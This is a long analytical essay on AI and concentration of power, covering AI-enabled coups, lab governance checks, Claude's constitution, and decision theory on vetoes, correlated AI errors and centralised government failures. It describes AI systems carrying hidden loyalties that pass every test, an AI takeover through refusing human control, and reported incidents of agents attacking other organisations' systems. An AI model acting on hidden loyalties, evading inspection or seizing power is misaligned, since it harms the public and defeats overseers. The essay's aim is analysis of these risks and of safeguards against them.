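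Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II. As king of Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, and during his reign the country limited child labour and gave many more men the vote. In the Congo, which he ruled as a private possession from 1885 to 1908, he depended on a small armed force, and his regime of forced labour contributed to the deaths of millions. Other political scientists, including Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, dispute the statistical evidence for the theory. Clarke and Stone argued in 2008 that many of the results disappear when the tests properly control for other features of democracy, though the theory's inventors have defended it with new tests.

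AI could make the coalition much smaller. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. A ruler with enough capable AI could replace all of them, and eventually even the people who helped with the coup. In the example, *W* and spending on public goods would both fall towards zero, and the ruler would not need to hand out private favours either. Everyone else's welfare would then depend on what the ruler happened to want.

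No lab leader is close to being able to do without other people, who still make the chips, run the power stations and do some of the research. OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 shows how much staff can matter. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board had to take Altman back. Dependence on staff does not always favour caution, since the board that OpenAI's employees opposed had reportedly acted partly on safety concerns. A threat to leave would carry much less weight at a lab where AI did most of the research.

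Even without a coup, rulers could come to need fewer people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken voting, consumer choice and less formal kinds of influence.

### How AI could weaken the checks on a coup

AI systems loyal to one leader would not refuse orders, object or strike. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the armed forces, where competition could push a government to deploy autonomous weapons before it had adequate safeguards. They think a coup using such systems could happen even in an established democracy.

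Inspections would catch some disloyal systems, but an AI with a hidden loyalty could appear to serve the law and the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. Unlike a human spy, who holds one job, a few compromised models could supply a whole AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues think leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk here, especially if they have already replaced their staff with AI that obeys only them.

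Courts, legislatures and rival companies can restrain a leader only if they have comparable capabilities. They would lack these if a few executives or officials had exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion or weapons research.

To address these problems, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

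Buying models from several suppliers is probably the hardest of these remedies to reconcile with a single controlling actor. If one lab's models had a hidden loyalty, a government that also used another lab's models would have some protection and a better chance of noticing. A country with only one licensed developer would give up that option. All the remedies also need to be in place early, because a leader who already had enough power could remove most of them.

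### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough, questions the assumption, common among people who want to prevent an AI takeover, that any human ruler would be better. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI for being honest and kind, and can monitor it much more closely than society monitors anyone. He therefore expects an average AI to behave better, by human standards, than an average person.

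But a person or AI that seized the world would not be average. Davidson accepts that an AI takeover would mean alignment had failed badly, though he thinks the failure might lie mainly in the AI's unwillingness to accept human control, and that its other values could still be fairly good. A person willing to take over would be more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might also be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

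Davidson himself gives a strong reason to doubt this. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer scores automatically, which rewards success more than kindness. He wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' systems in 2026. Those incidents make it harder to extrapolate from a chatbot's polite behaviour, though they don't show what the agents would do if they controlled the world.

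LessWrong commenters raised other objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because the values of an AI that took over would then be much worse. Another argued that a misaligned AI was far more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. As long as people survive under a tyrant, their situation might still improve.

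A third commenter doubted that a human ruler would spare everyone else. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and Hitler protected his inner circle partly for that reason. A ruler who could replace anybody with an AI would lack this motive. Someone replied that most human desires, beyond physical ones, involve other people, such as wanting their love or submission. That makes extinction less likely, but it still leaves people at risk of being forced to submit.

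The extinction argument seems the best reason to prefer a human ruler, though it depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to kill everyone. It would still not justify an insider who seized power to prevent an AI takeover. If human takeover would be a tenth as bad as AI takeover, an insider who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% might think a coup was worth it. That reasoning holds only if the coup would remove the danger. A person using AI to overpower everyone else would have to trust it with enormous power, while shutting out most of the people who could help keep it under control. This would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

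### The case for a secure ruler

Supporters of a benevolent holder can also argue that people often behave badly in pursuit of power because they are insecure. They fear rivals, need money, or have to satisfy violent backers. Davidson's note allows that a world leader with advanced technology and material abundance would have less to gain from mistreating anyone, and might behave more morally once secure. Such a ruler could also take time to reflect, with no election or war to force a decision.

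Even a mostly selfish ruler might be generous, because generosity would cost so little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger and the ruler kept 90% of it, everyone else would still share ten times today's output.

But wealth has not reliably had this effect. Leopold was already a rich king, and his throne in Belgium did not depend on brutality in the Congo. One LessWrong commenter observed that wealthy people usually keep wanting more and share little of it with strangers. Wealth also cannot satisfy some desires, such as a wish for revenge or for everyone to follow one religion. A secure ruler has one less motive for cruelty, but also no need to stop if others object. The argument is most convincing for someone who was kind before gaining power, and the people most determined to gain it may not be kind.

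### Who could overrule a lab's leaders now

Several checks already apply to the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but in most cases people close to the company could weaken them:

| Check | What it could stop | Who could weaken or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A chief executive who has lost the trust of most directors | Founders and employees together, on one reading |
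| OpenAI Foundation | A model's release, or a company board it distrusts | Its own directors, most of whom also direct the company |
| Claude's constitution | Claude's help with an illegitimate seizure of power | Anthropic |
| Government oversight | Illegal conduct that officials know about | Legislators, or a head of government who sides with the company |

The Trust elects most of Anthropic's board and can remove those directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could therefore stop a chief executive only through the directors they choose.

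On 7 October, before the company listed its shares, the forum user loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty. That left the Trust without a majority, with three directors against three others. One of the others was Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The agreement governing the Trust was not public, so outsiders could not tell how someone might dissolve the Trust. The trustees choose their own successors.

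The founders' special share decides most other shareholder votes, which makes them a second centre of power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets them vote only on certain matters. The founders therefore have a reason to keep their staff's support, but this check will weaken if AI leaves the company with only a few employees.

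The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it for 90 days, as Lichtenberg reports. Until then they can restrain one another, which is useful against a single rogue founder but not against a united group. Anthropic has also used an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

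Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public good against profit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this gives Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures that good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. But the Foundation's board and the company's board largely overlap, so the directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Halting a release also does little to stop executives from using a model privately, which is the greater coup risk.

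Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The reasoning is close to selectorate theory. Such seizures have always needed "many hands", and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as the same check that a soldier's or an official's refusal would. The constitution also tells Claude to stop helping Anthropic if the company engages in extreme misconduct.

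But the constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even then. That is a sensible precaution while nobody can be sure of an AI's values, but it would let Anthropic's leaders retrain a model that refused them. They could also use a different model, since the constitution does not fully cover some models Anthropic trains for specialised purposes. So the constitution would mainly protect against a leader who lacked the staff, time or secrecy to change the training.

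Governments have far more power over a lab than its trustees do, but they can use it only if they know what the lab is doing. In 2025 California passed a law that protects lab employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks from using their own models internally. Such reports are valuable because an abuse of power could begin with a model that no customer has seen.

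### Cotra's two rules

Cotra proposes two rules for AI companies. They would have to sell any model they use internally, which addresses exclusive access, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, which addresses loyalty to one leader.

Under the sales rule, police, rivals and ordinary customers could defend themselves with the same AI the company had. The rule would also need to cover computing power and price, because otherwise the company could run a million copies for itself and offer customers a thousand, or charge a price nobody could pay. Even a short delay before a sale could matter once AI greatly speeds up research.

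The sales rule also conflicts with safety, since some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. Read strictly, the rule would stop the companies using those models internally too, which might be its greatest benefit. They would still need an exemption for testing, and a company could then describe much of its research as testing. Selling only to vetted governments, auditors and competitors would be safer and closer to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, but it would still help competitors catch up. Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less time for alignment, so the rule might reduce the danger from a company's leaders while increasing the danger from its AI.

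The obedience rule would restore some of the protection people provide by refusing illegal orders. Unlike Claude's constitution, it would rest on standards the company did not write. But laws have gaps, and a leader might gain a great deal of power without breaking any. A government could also change the law. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks full or partial nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch would control much of what the AI is aligned to. An AI that obeyed every valid law might then help a president entrench himself, or help one country dominate others whose laws it had no duty to follow.

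The constitution covers some of these cases because it requires the AI to consider whether power is legitimate as well as whether it is legal. This takes more judgement from the AI, and people would disagree with some of its decisions. Training models both to obey the law and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power would be better than either alone, provided courts could still correct the models' mistakes.

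Cotra wants outside verification of both rules, and internal controls that would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do something else. Hidden loyalties are especially hard for a verifier to detect, because a model that has one could still obey the law in every test. The verifier would need access to the training process and to models in internal use, and a guarantee that the company could not end the inspection. METR had no such guarantee at Anthropic, which ended one of METR's checks midway.

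## How errors pass through one decision-maker or several

A lab's leaders could obey every law, want the best for everyone, and still release a system that causes a catastrophe because they misjudged it. Adding decision-makers can make such a mistake less likely or more likely, depending on what each has the power to do.

### Vetoes and independent launches

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares ways of organising people who make mistakes. In its model, each judge looks at a proposed project and reports only whether it seems good or bad. Suppose each judge approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and the judges err independently. If two judges must both approve, 64% of good projects go ahead (0.8²) and only 4% of bad ones (0.2²). If one approval is enough, 96% of good projects go ahead, but so do 36% of bad ones.

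Sah and Stiglitz call a system a hierarchy when both judges must approve a proposal and a polyarchy when either judge's approval is enough. The names are confusing here because their hierarchy consists of two people who each have a veto. A sole ruler corresponds to a single judge, who approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

When two judges disagree about a project, either should be free to go ahead if such projects are worth doing on average; otherwise, both should have to agree. The better arrangement therefore depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of proposals to release a powerful AI system are good and worth 1 each, a bad release is worth -100, and releasing nothing is worth 0.

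| Who must approve | Good releases that go ahead | Bad releases that go ahead | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 20% | −1.28 |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% | 0.18 |
| All of three | 51% | 0.8% | 0.38 |
| All of four | 41% | 0.2% | 0.35 |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% | −2.74 |
| Any of five | Almost 100% | 67% | −5.82 |

With these stakes, letting a single judge decide is worse than releasing nothing. Adding a second and then a third judge with a veto helps, but a fourth veto blocks more good than harm. Five judges who can each act alone are the most dangerous arrangement in the table.

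Having several decision-makers can therefore be the safest arrangement or the most dangerous one, depending on whether all must agree or any one can act alone. Today's labs can mostly act alone, since none needs a competitor's consent to train or release a model. Buterin's plan for AI chips would give each of the three international bodies a veto, because all three would have to sign. People who fear a world of many labs and people who trust checks and balances could both be right, because they may have different arrangements in mind.

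Vetoes reduce the risk only if they apply to the dangerous step. If shutting down a dangerous system required unanimous consent, every extra member would make a catastrophe more likely. Baruch refused for a similar reason in 1946 to let any country veto the punishment of violators. A safe design would require many people to agree before a system is released but only a few to halt it.

A defender of central control could reply that a single ruler can always hand out vetoes if they work best. Sah and Stiglitz considered a similar objection. They answered that a central authority with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when circumstances call for it, so its delegation is equivalent to real independence only if it firmly commits itself not to interfere. (Sah (1991) also predicted that results would vary more under central rule, which the record of governments can test.)

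### When the most optimistic decides

Independent launches can be dangerous even when no one is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If any of them can act alone, the initiative goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

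Suppose an initiative's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With *N* agents, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which reaches about 50% with four. The same assumptions give these results for five agents under different rules:

| Rule | Harmful initiative (value −1) goes ahead | Beneficial initiative (value +1) goes ahead |
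|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One agent decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

This supports central control up to a point. Bostrom and his co-authors show that even a rule letting the tallest agent decide would remove the curse. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule works because the decision no longer falls to the most optimistic agent. But a majority vote does better than a single decider in both columns. Requiring unanimity blocks almost every harmful initiative but also most of the beneficial ones, because the most pessimistic agent now decides. The paper's examples of this include vetoes in the UN Security Council.

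A vote and a sole decider both work only if everyone else complies. If five labs vote and the outvoted labs launch anyway, the unilateralist's curse returns. The argument therefore supports having one binding decision, but several people can make it. The decision may not even need an enforcer. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February, though they were not competing for anything as valuable as AGI.

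A lab can also correct for the curse on its own by treating its rivals' reluctance as evidence that it has missed something. In one version of the model, agents do best if each acts only when its estimate exceeds a threshold, which is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of defiance better than its failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. For AI, much depends on what the dissenter does. Others can check and answer a whistleblower's warning, but they may be unable to undo the launch of a superintelligence.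 A lab could therefore sensibly let any employee raise an alarm alone while requiring more than one person to approve a launch.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

The case for majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them is right more often than one judge, and is almost certain to be right if the group is large enough. For five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

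10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Loyalty can remove this gain. If two of the five always vote with the chair, the chair's choice always has a majority, and the group is right 70% of the time, as often as the chair alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that judges who never meet can still share errors if they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. Suppose that 80% of cases are ordinary, and each judge gets 80% of those right. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge gets only 30% of those right. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right only 79% of the time. With more judges, the figure never reaches 81%, and it settles at 80% for very large groups, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong in misleading cases. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of this result,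 in which adding judges never eliminates the error if shared circumstances can make the whole committee worse than chance.

AI models have a lot in common, so they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Together they gave about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. On one set of questions, the models' unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, while unanimous answers from independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

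Copies of one model add even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and code. Repeated answers from one model were so similar that a majority vote of three was almost no better than a single answer.

Shared errors weaken vetoes as well as majorities. The errors of Kohli's models had an average correlation of 0.39 on one dataset. At that level, two judges who each approve 20% of bad projects would both approve about 10% of them (0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

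Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried to detect what models believed from their internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. Better models may not solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models that are now old, but found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

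Some disagreement among advisers is therefore healthy. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. If twenty advisers always agree on hard questions, their leader should suspect that they are not independent.

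### What a central authority can know

A ruler with excellent judgement could still lack the necessary facts. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge needed to plan an economy exists only in pieces scattered among many people. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are half empty this week, a detail that statistics for a central planner would leave out. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know the cause.

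Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. A central body might therefore judge a training method well but not know how a system will behave in a particular hospital or power grid. Outsiders may notice problems in specific settings first, as Transluce did when it found OpenAI's agents misbehaving on government websites.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think powerful AI could largely overcome Hayek's objection by turning local know-how into data that can be sent anywhere and letting a central authority process far more of it. In their simplest model, with a headquarters and two local managers, central ownership is sure to be better once knowledge can travel and coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of that value the manager could achieve without headquarters.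 If α is a half, the threshold is 2.5.

They accept that rare situations, unusual preferences and communication delays would still favour local decisions, and that AI agents could create more contingencies. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could equally give local people the knowledge that headquarters has now. He also questions whether a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies.

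A superintelligent ruler would probably be much better informed than any past planner. But it would still need people to report honestly, and they might have reasons not to. It also could not help people decide whether to build it, so they would have to judge whether it was safe using what they knew beforehand.

### A lab judging its own system

When a lab decides alone whether a new system is safe, the judgment is made by a few people who have much in common. They have seen the same test results, and many own shares in the company and joined because they agreed with its view of AI risk. If their AI advisers are copies of the system under review, or closely related to it, those advisers may well miss the same flaws.

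Suppose a lab relies on its safety team, its executives and its AI reviewers, and each of the three would miss 20% of dangerous systems. If their errors were independent, only 0.8% of dangerous systems would get past all three. But if half of each one's misses came from a shared blind spot, about 10% would get past all three, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring this below 10%.

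Formal procedures can look more independent than they are, as OpenAI's overlapping boards show. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the board that oversees frontier models consists of four of the company's own officers, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under its framework, G42 also presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model already found to be clearly below that threshold. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier evaluation carries over to G42's.

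A lab would gain more from one reviewer with different evidence and a different employer than from many more copies of its own model. The reviewer could be a government testing centre or a nonprofit evaluator, and should reach a verdict before hearing the lab's. A rival's safety team would also know what to look for, though it might block a release for commercial reasons. To limit this risk, the lab could require approval from two of three outside reviewers. Li and Hai's results support a stricter rule when wrongly approving something does more harm, as it would here. The reviewers would also need the power to stop a release, or the lab would still decide alone.

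The curse poses a further problem for a lab that wants to replace five independent decision-makers with itself. The 16% figure in the table assumes that the sole decider is no more optimistic than the others, as when the tallest agent is chosen. But a lab that is unusually confident its systems are safe is more likely to win a race, because more cautious labs slow down. If the most optimistic of the five became the sole decider, the chance of the harmful launch would still be 58%.

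## What the record of governments shows about centralised error

Economists have compared the results of many degrees of central control across countries, whereas calculations about fallible judges rest on assumed error rates. These comparisons mostly look at economic growth, which is only a rough guide to the quality of a government's decisions. Government errors in famines, wars and the Covid pandemic are closer to the kind that matters most for AI, but there are far fewer cases to study.

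### The best results and the worst

Sah predicted in 1991 that results would vary more under central rule, comparing rulers to investment managers. Suppose a country divides its wealth equally among several independent managers of differing skill. The expected return is the same as with one manager, but the actual return varies less because good and bad results partly offset each other. If one manager's yearly results have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percentage points, the combined results of four have a standard deviation of 5.

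Sah argued that one bad dictator can damage a country so badly that it performs poorly long afterwards, which makes a wide spread of outcomes more harmful than it looks. He did not claim that dictatorships would do worse on average.

A supporter of central rule could answer that a country will choose a single ruler more carefully. Sah considered this argument and pointed to imperial China, which selected its officials by elaborate examinations for about two thousand years. But candidates learn to pass such tests through coaching, and the tests change more slowly than the qualities a society needs. He also warned against selective examples. South Korea and Singapore grew quickly under centralised governments, but most developing countries had centralised governments, and most of those did badly.

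Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, largely confirmed the prediction. Growth varied more in centralised societies, both between countries and over time within each country, and both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Bryan Caplan, in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, reports that the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large. He adds that the figures for the Communist countries look bogus in hindsight, so the true spread may be wider.

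It is less clear that rulers' decisions cause the spread. Many autocracies are poor and depend on exports whose prices swing, which could also cause it. *Democracy and Policy Stability* supports Sah's explanation, since it finds that democracies change their fiscal and trade policies less over time and that this accounts for much of their steadier growth. But Easterly's *Benevolent Autocrats* finds that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially in autocracies. If the main cause were differences in how wise dictators are, growth should vary mostly between leaders.

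### How much one leader matters

To measure a leader's effect on growth, researchers need changes of leader that the economy did not cause. Governments often fall because growth is already poor, so simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader could mislead. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may have economic causes, and compared growth in the five years before each death with the five years after.

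Economic growth changed much more around these leaders' deaths than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The death of a democratic leader had no detectable effect on growth.

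In Mozambique, one of the more dramatic cases, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in an air crash in 1986. But across all 57 cases growth was as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was almost exactly zero, as Sah's argument would suggest.

Jones and Olken found strong effects of leaders among autocrats who ruled without political parties, and none among autocrats who ruled with them. Legislatures made a similar difference. These groups are small, so the details are uncertain, and the study could have missed a modest effect of democratic leaders. If the pattern is real, rulers' personal quality matters most where no organisation can restrain them.

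This suggests that an excellent ruler could do a great deal of good, which might encourage a supporter of a benevolent holder, but it is hard to know who is excellent. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much individual leaders since 1950 contributed to growth, separately from luck, regional booms and the country's usual growth rate. Of 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete data, only about 45 had an effect they could distinguish from zero.

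In simulations, the average growth rate during a leader's term, which most people use to judge leaders, gave worse estimates of their effect than assuming that every leader had none. The best method divided this average by six, so a leader whose country grew 6 points faster than expected would get credit for roughly 1 point. Seretse Khama of Botswana, a celebrated leader, ranked highest. The most clearly harmful leader was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on crippling sanctions.

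Easterly and Pennings agree that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies. But growth there is also noisier, so autocrats do not dominate the list of leaders with clear effects. Their 2025 version reaches much the same conclusion with a newer statistical method. The main weakness of their work is that most leaders did not leave office by accident, so the estimates for individual leaders are not strictly causal.

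### Whether democracies grow faster

Central rule could have a wide spread of results and still do better on average. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a country that became democratic was about 20% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. The study covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries tend to become democratic after a temporary fall in income, so the study adjusts for recent growth to avoid crediting democracy with an ordinary recovery. Two other methods gave similar results.

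That is less than 1% of extra growth a year, and the estimate may be too high. Eberhardt, in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found a long-run gain of about 10%. Eberhardt had earlier shown that the original estimate was sensitive to removing a few observations.

*The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) finds the opposite effect for this century. It estimates that between 2001 and 2019, an increase in democracy about as large as the difference between Mexico and Denmark slowed growth by 2 percentage points a year. To separate cause from correlation, Narita and Sudo used historical facts that helped shape countries' institutions, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each colony. These facts could affect growth in other ways, and Narita and Sudo accept that none of their five methods is ideal. They also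 compare different countries, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues follow the same countries as their governments change.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025, revised January 2026) separates autocracies with functioning political parties or other institutions from "personalist" ones, where one person or a small group holds power. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

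With further controls, personalist rule had a clear negative effect in three of the seven main comparisons, and institutionalised autocracies never did significantly worse than democracies. The result depends heavily on how researchers measure personal rule. The six measures that Blattman and colleagues use agree only weakly, and they differ even on whether Mao's China was personalist.

These findings weaken the claim that central rule always performs badly. An autocracy whose ruler has to work with an established party may match a democracy on growth. The evidence counts more against giving power to one person or a small circle, and control of AI by a lab's leaders would probably begin that way.

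### Numbers that please the ruler

All of these comparisons rely on official statistics, which an autocrat can falsify more easily than a democratic government can. After the Soviet census of 1937 gave results that displeased the leadership, the state executed the officials in charge of it.

The economist Luis Martínez used satellite records of night-time light to test whether governments falsify their growth figures. A country's brightness at night tends to rise as its economy grows and is very hard to fake. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* describes his results for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

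Martínez found that differences in economic structure and development, which could make light track income differently in autocracies, did not explain the gap. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), reports that the gap was wider in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. This pattern is hard to explain by differences in industry.

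False statistics may explain some of what Narita and Sudo found, but only a small part. An autocracy that reported 4% growth would really have grown by about 3%, an exaggeration of about 1 point, while their estimate implies a gap of about 6 points between countries as different as China and the United States.

Governments sometimes falsify figures to impress foreigners or investors. Figures that subordinates falsify to please the ruler are more dangerous, because the ruler may act on them.

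### China's famine of 1959–61

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The Communist Party merged farms into huge communes and sent many farmers to build dams or make steel in small furnaces. A year earlier it had punished hundreds of thousands of people for criticising it, so local officials had good reason to report success.

Officials competed to report record harvests, and each level of government passed the figures up or inflated them further. China's official grain harvest for 1958 was 375 million tons, but the real harvest was about 200 million, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The government believed it had a large surplus, so it planted less grain for 1959, kept exporting it, and took more from the countryside than the year before, although the harvest had fallen.

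In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign. Mao circulated the letter to the party's leaders at their meeting in Lushan, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then began a new campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, which made honest reports even more dangerous. Deaths peaked in 1960. The government did not begin to retreat seriously until late that year, about sixteen months after Peng's letter. In 1961 it cut its demands on farmers and imported nearly 6 million tonnes of grain.

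Nobody knows how many people died in China's Great Famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in rural areas. *Agency and Famine in China’s Sichuan Province* lists historians' estimates, including 32.5 million by Cao Shuji, 36 million by Yang Jisheng and over 45 million by Frank Dikötter. It describes some of the published figures as implausible and says scholars are unlikely ever to agree, partly because families and officials under-reported infant deaths. A review in the London Review of Books says that Dikötter's figure is 10 million higher than most experts' estimates but "not preposterous".

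Lies and repression do not fully explain who died. In an earlier draft, Meng and colleagues calculated that food production in 1959 was 13% lower than in 1958 but still almost three times what was needed to prevent deaths from famine. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the pattern in normal years.

Their explanation is the way the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, according to the harvest it expected, and took a larger share from productive regions. It could not adjust the quotas when the harvest turned out worse. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could starve the better farmland. Suppose that each person needs 75 units of food to survive, and that the government sets quotas meant to leave everyone 110. The harvest then comes in 20% lower than expected everywhere:

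| Units of food per person | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 90 | 10 |
| Actual harvest | 160 | 96 |
| Left to eat | 70 | 86 |

Only the more productive region starves. If the two regions have equal populations, the countryside still has an average of 78 units of food per person, enough for everyone if someone moved food between the regions. According to a longer abstract of the same study, *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, the inflexible quotas were necessary to produce the pattern of deaths.

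In this example the centre has an out-of-date forecast and no quick way to correct it, even though nobody lies and the ruler wishes nobody harm. Better technology could solve that problem, since satellites can now estimate a harvest before anyone collects it. But it would not have saved Peng, who lost his post for giving Mao accurate information.

### Sen's claim about famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued, in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and elsewhere, that no major famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. A famine is usually easy to prevent, because it threatens a small part of the population and the government can give those people food or paid work. An elected government with a free press has strong reasons to do so, since newspapers will report the deaths and voters will punish it. India's last major famine killed perhaps 3 million people in Bengal in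 1943, under British rule. India has had serious crop failures since independence, but no famine comparable to China's.

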